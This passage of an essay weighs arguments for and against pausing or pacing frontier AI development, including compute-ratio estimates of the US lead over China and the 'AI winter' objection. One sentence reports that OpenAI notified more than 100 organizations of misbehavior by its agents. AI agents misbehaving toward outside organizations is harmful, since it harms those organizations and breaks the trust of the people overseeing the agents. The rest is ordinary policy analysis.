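Lifland and his colleagues think it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can make it safe.

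The underlying disagreement is about how much safety work remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if careful management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". The United States might manage the work alone if it takes a year or two, but if it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead is long enough and an international agreement will be necessary.

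The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too. Even so, the United States could stop alone for at most about a year without giving up its lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the American advantage that matters is compute, not months of lead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, he estimates that the American company can do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could use part of its lead to work on safety and still match its rival's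 research speed with a fraction of its own chips.

His figures fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9). This allows a rough check of Dean and Larsen's plan to cap capability research at 20% of compute. If the Chinese company has 1 unit of compute and uses 66% of it for capability research, that is 0.66 units. The capped American company uses 20% of 3.5 units, or 0.70, so it keeps pace. Under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen also consider, it would work at about 89% of its rival's speed.

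China could weaken this argument by pooling its compute, an objection that Parrack considers. I assume the largest American company has a quarter of all American compute, which would give it only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese national project. With the 20% cap, the company would work at about 83% of the project's speed if the project also used 66% of its compute for capability research. Pacing would still be feasible for a while, but not indefinitely.

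Theft could matter more than either side's chips, because a lead is of little use if a rival can copy the model. American companies aren't yet secure against a determined government. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both think slower progress could protect the American lead by giving companies time to improve their security. The 18,000 issues Anthropic found suggest that this will take a lot of work.

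Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow anyone down in the long run. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such problems. This is plausible, but if a slower pace reliably led to faster progress, competing companies would adopt it without a law.

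### The case against any slowdown

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) raises the objection closest to George's, arguing that a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period in which hardly anyone funds the field. In this view, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and the investment depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, frightened investors would withdraw their money, and only the slow improvement of chips would remain. George likewise expected a check on one trade to spread to others and outlast its cause.

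This would be a disaster according to wolajacy, who considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to argue that if no one builds it, everyone dies. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure aging can reasonably accept more risk than someone who doesn't, particularly if they care mostly about people alive today. But they should still prefer to wait a year or two if that made success much more likely and they were confident development would resume.

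In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) compares the fear of stopping AI forever to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. She also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

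Her first point seems right over decades. Over a few years wolajacy may have a case, since investors who lost heavily in a pause might be slow to return, and research teams would break up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but he supports choosing a speed that institutions can handle. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing means, so opponents attack plans that supporters haven't proposed, and supporters promise benefits that may never come.

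Small restraints do not seem to frighten investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period and its delay, though one morning's price is weak evidence of how markets would react to a real pause. Investors would find a stop with no stated end much harder to plan around than a 90-day wait, which is another reason to name the milestone before the stop begins.
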